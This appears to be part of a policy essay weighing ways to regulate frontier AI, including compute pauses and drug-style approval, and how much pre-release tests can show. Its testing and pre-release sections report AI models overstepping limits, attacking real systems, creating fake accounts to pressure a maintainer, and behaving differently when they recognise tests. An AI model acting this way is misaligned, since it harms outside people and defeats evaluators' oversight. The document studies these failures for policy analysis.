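Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom works for the campaign group PauseAI, propose a "Compute Pause Button" to close this gap. Governments would track chips from the factory to the user, check buyers' identities, limit production and audit the records. Chips might also have a cap on operations or need a licence to keep working. They concede that some of these mechanisms, particularly the hardware changes, are not ready.

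Under their example limits, inspectors would have to track both the size of chip clusters and how long they run. A cluster that performs 10²⁰ operations a second would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 28 hours. One with a hundredth of that capacity would get there in 116 days, so a limit on cluster size alone would not stop a patient violator. To build a registry, regulators would also have to find the chips that companies had already bought. Atmospheric measurements gave the Montreal Protocol an independent check and exposed the secret use of CFC-11, but no comparable record exists for AI training.

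Within one country, a government could fine or close a company that broke the rule. Across borders, the nearest equivalent to the Montreal Protocol's trade limits would be to refuse advanced chips to countries that stayed out of an agreement. That threat is strong only while those countries cannot make good chips themselves. Carpenter and Ezell worry that developers would move to places with weaker rules, but they also report that the opposite happened with drugs, where Europe once had looser standards than the United States and then tightened them.

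### The argument over an FDA for AI

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a regulator's power to veto. Companies have less reason to test thoroughly if the regulator can't reject their product, and the regulator needs the test results to make a decision. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the conditions that support drug approval exist yet for frontier AI.

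Regulators would find it harder to define the product for an AI model than for a drug. A drug is a particular molecule, so data from thousands of patients all describe the same product. After a developer releases a model, other companies can retrain it, connect it to new tools or remove its safeguards. Each change may alter the risk, so a regulator would have to decide which changes require a new application, and whether the original developer or the company that made the change should file it.

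Nobody has a full list of the harms to test for in frontier AI. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage and can estimate how common it is. AI experts may be unable to estimate the probability of a harm they can name, and may fail to imagine others. Carpenter and Ezell liken tests in which experts try to provoke bad behaviour from an AI model to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

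Someone could also steal a dangerous AI model and run it elsewhere, whereas most drug side effects affect only the patient. Even the FDA struggles to enforce its demands after approving a drug. Companies owed 85 follow-up studies on drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of an approval system for frontier AI. American drug law developed gradually, beginning in 1906 with powers to act only after a product was on sale and reaching its modern form in 1962. The two suggest that registration, reporting and shared testing standards could teach regulators how to run such a system for AI. On that view, a disclosure law such as the FRONTIER Act would be a first step toward approval. They acknowledge the main objection to this gradual path, that a catastrophe might happen before regulators have learned enough.

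AI Now Institute makes a stronger case for acting before a product reaches the market, though it takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency. It thinks approval suits finished applications best. For example, a regulator can ask whether a program that screens job applicants works, and reject it if the company has no proof. The institute wants evidence of both benefit and safety so that the two can be weighed against each other. For the general models on which applications are built, it doubts that testers could identify the possible harms in advance, and suggests that rules for banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system may be a better guide. The main approval bills in Congress cover these general models.

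The idea of an "FDA for AI" reached the White House when National Economic Council director Kevin Hassett said the administration was considering releasing advanced models only after they were "proven safe". Chief of staff Susie Wiles later played down the remark. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that drugs take 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models often last 10 to 15 months. Delay could hold back medicine, cybersecurity and much of the economy at once. But most of a drug's development time goes to discovery and trials, and FDA review averages a little over a year. An AI test could take weeks, though the greater danger is that such a short test would reveal little.

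The essay also predicts that approval would protect large companies, which can afford lawyers and survive delays, from competition by start-ups, universities and open-source developers. A high compute threshold would spare most small developers, but not necessarily those who modify large models. Carpenter and Ezell agree that small organisations would find compliance harder. They also think approval works better in an industry with few firms, because officials can watch them all, so the concentration that critics fear would make the rule easier to enforce.

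The essay's last argument objects on constitutional grounds, since models produce speech and American courts rarely let officials require people to get permission before speaking. Daniel Bernstein won twice with a similar argument against the encryption controls.

### How much a test can show

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and turned off the safeguards that released models have. In 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

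Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the run with no internet connection. They stopped it just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four of these additions, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm someone real. With all 16, it still attacked every time. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

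Six of the seven models in that comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they called the attack harmful. A regulator who relied on questions would have passed all six. To catch the problem, the regulator would have to observe models working on long, difficult tasks, which is slower and more expensive.

The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. That may not mean it is safer, because it mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be under test, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

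Recognising a test can make a model behave better because it thinks it is being observed, or worse because it treats the victims as imaginary. Mythos 5 often behaved badly because it had decided, on weak evidence, that the victims were imaginary. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to count bad behaviour as evidence even when a model has written that nothing is real.

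Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from ordinary use in *EvalDetectBench*. They gave 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real users, and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rank the test as more test-like about 76 percent of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, would do so 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Within each company's family, the newest model did best. The experiment did not measure how often models consider the question unprompted.

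Models' ability to recognise tests affects whether approval is better than a ban. In the worked example of a product that might do harm of 2,000, approval was better only if the test caught at least 70 percent of harmful products. Suppose a test catches 95 percent of the dangerous models that don't recognise it and none of those that do. Nobody knows what share of dangerous models would recognise the test and behave well, but if it is 26 percent, the test catches 0.95 × 0.74, or about 70 percent, and approval loses its advantage.

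AI testers can run the same model thousands of times, which is an advantage over drug companies. At a rate of 9 in 43, ten runs would have had a 90 percent chance of showing the bad behaviour at least once. But repetition cannot correct for a model that recognises the test. The FDA's old requirement of two trials worked because a useless drug that passed one by chance was unlikely to pass the other, whereas a model that recognises one test will probably recognise the next.

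Testers can also run out of tasks hard enough to find a model's limits. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5, METR tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time and information to give a more confident answer. For the next version, METR (2026) had ten business days of access under an unpaid agreement, relied mainly on data from Anthropic, and gave the company a chance to edit the summary.

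Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined for METR Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a reason that weakens with every release. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

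A later review was less open. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A law could give a licensing agency the same right to a company's data that the FDA has. That would remove one weakness of these reviews, but it would not solve the problem of models recognising when they are being tested.

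### Danger before release

The FDA's control over a drug begins before the first human trial. An AI rule that applied only at release would not cover what happens while a company is building and testing a model.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, separate from the British one, in which its models broke into outside systems. An evaluation partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 records of test runs. In August it discovered that the search had missed some records, which contained a fourth case from January, so that break-in went unnoticed for about seven months even though the company held the evidence. Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

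Companies also use models internally before releasing them to the public. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic's August report covers an unreleased model that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Calvin objects that one of Anthropic's two safety frameworks has no binding rules on internal use, and Amodei defends the framework as necessary for flexibility.

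For these reasons Carpenter and Ezell ask whether approval should start earlier, with a large training run, a major modification or the operation of a large data center. The Sanders and Casar bill would do this by requiring companies to file plans before development. A model would be harder to judge before training because nobody could test it yet. Officials could still check whether the company had secured its computers and isolated its tests. Adequate isolation would have prevented the break-ins.

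### OpenAI's decision on Astra

Without a regulator, companies decide for themselves whether to release a model. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended, according to Reuters. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

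The decision is good evidence that internal tests can find serious faults and that a company will sometimes give up revenue because of them. It is weaker evidence that self-regulation is enough. OpenAI chose the standard, ran the tests and judged the results, much as drug companies did before 1938. The public learns about a withheld model only if the company or a journalist reveals it, and cannot see which released models a stricter judge would have stopped. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether the successor passed because OpenAI fixed the fault or because the new model was better at recognising tests.

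A company can also change its own rules. Anthropic's current safety policy drops an earlier promise to slow down or stop, even alone, if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei's reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, lists sacrifices the company has made for safety, including delaying Mythos and adopting strict safeguards against biological weapons. He also argues that Anthropic influences other companies far more when its models are among the best. That may be true, but the argument gives the company a safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to keep releasing models.

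### The nearest historical cases

Each proposal resembles an earlier rule in its design, and differs from it in at least one condition that helped to decide the outcome.

| Proposal | Closest case | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Blinding lasers, which governments banned before armies used them in battle | The lasers had little military value, and negotiators could define them |
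| American pause above a compute threshold | The 1973 speed limit on civil aircraft | The limit also bound foreign airliners over American cities, but a foreign model can reach Americans from abroad |
| Joint pause enforced through chips | The Montreal Protocol | Air samples exposed secret production of CFCs |
| Ban on self-improving models | The 2014 pause on risky virus research | Officials controlled the grants, but private money pays for AI |
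| Approval before release | Drug approval since 1962 | A model can do damage before release and may recognise the test |
| Power to block a release | The 1938 drug law | A company had to submit safety evidence before it could sell |
| Voluntary audits and company standards | The 1974 recombinant DNA pause | Scientists gave up little, and their competitors stopped too |

The table omits the encryption controls because they resemble part of several proposals. A published model spreads as easily as an encryption program did. Training a new frontier model, however, is more like running a CFC factory, because it still takes thousands of chips in one place or a great deal of time. A government that wanted to restrict a particular model would have to act during its training, or at the latest before anyone published the weights.
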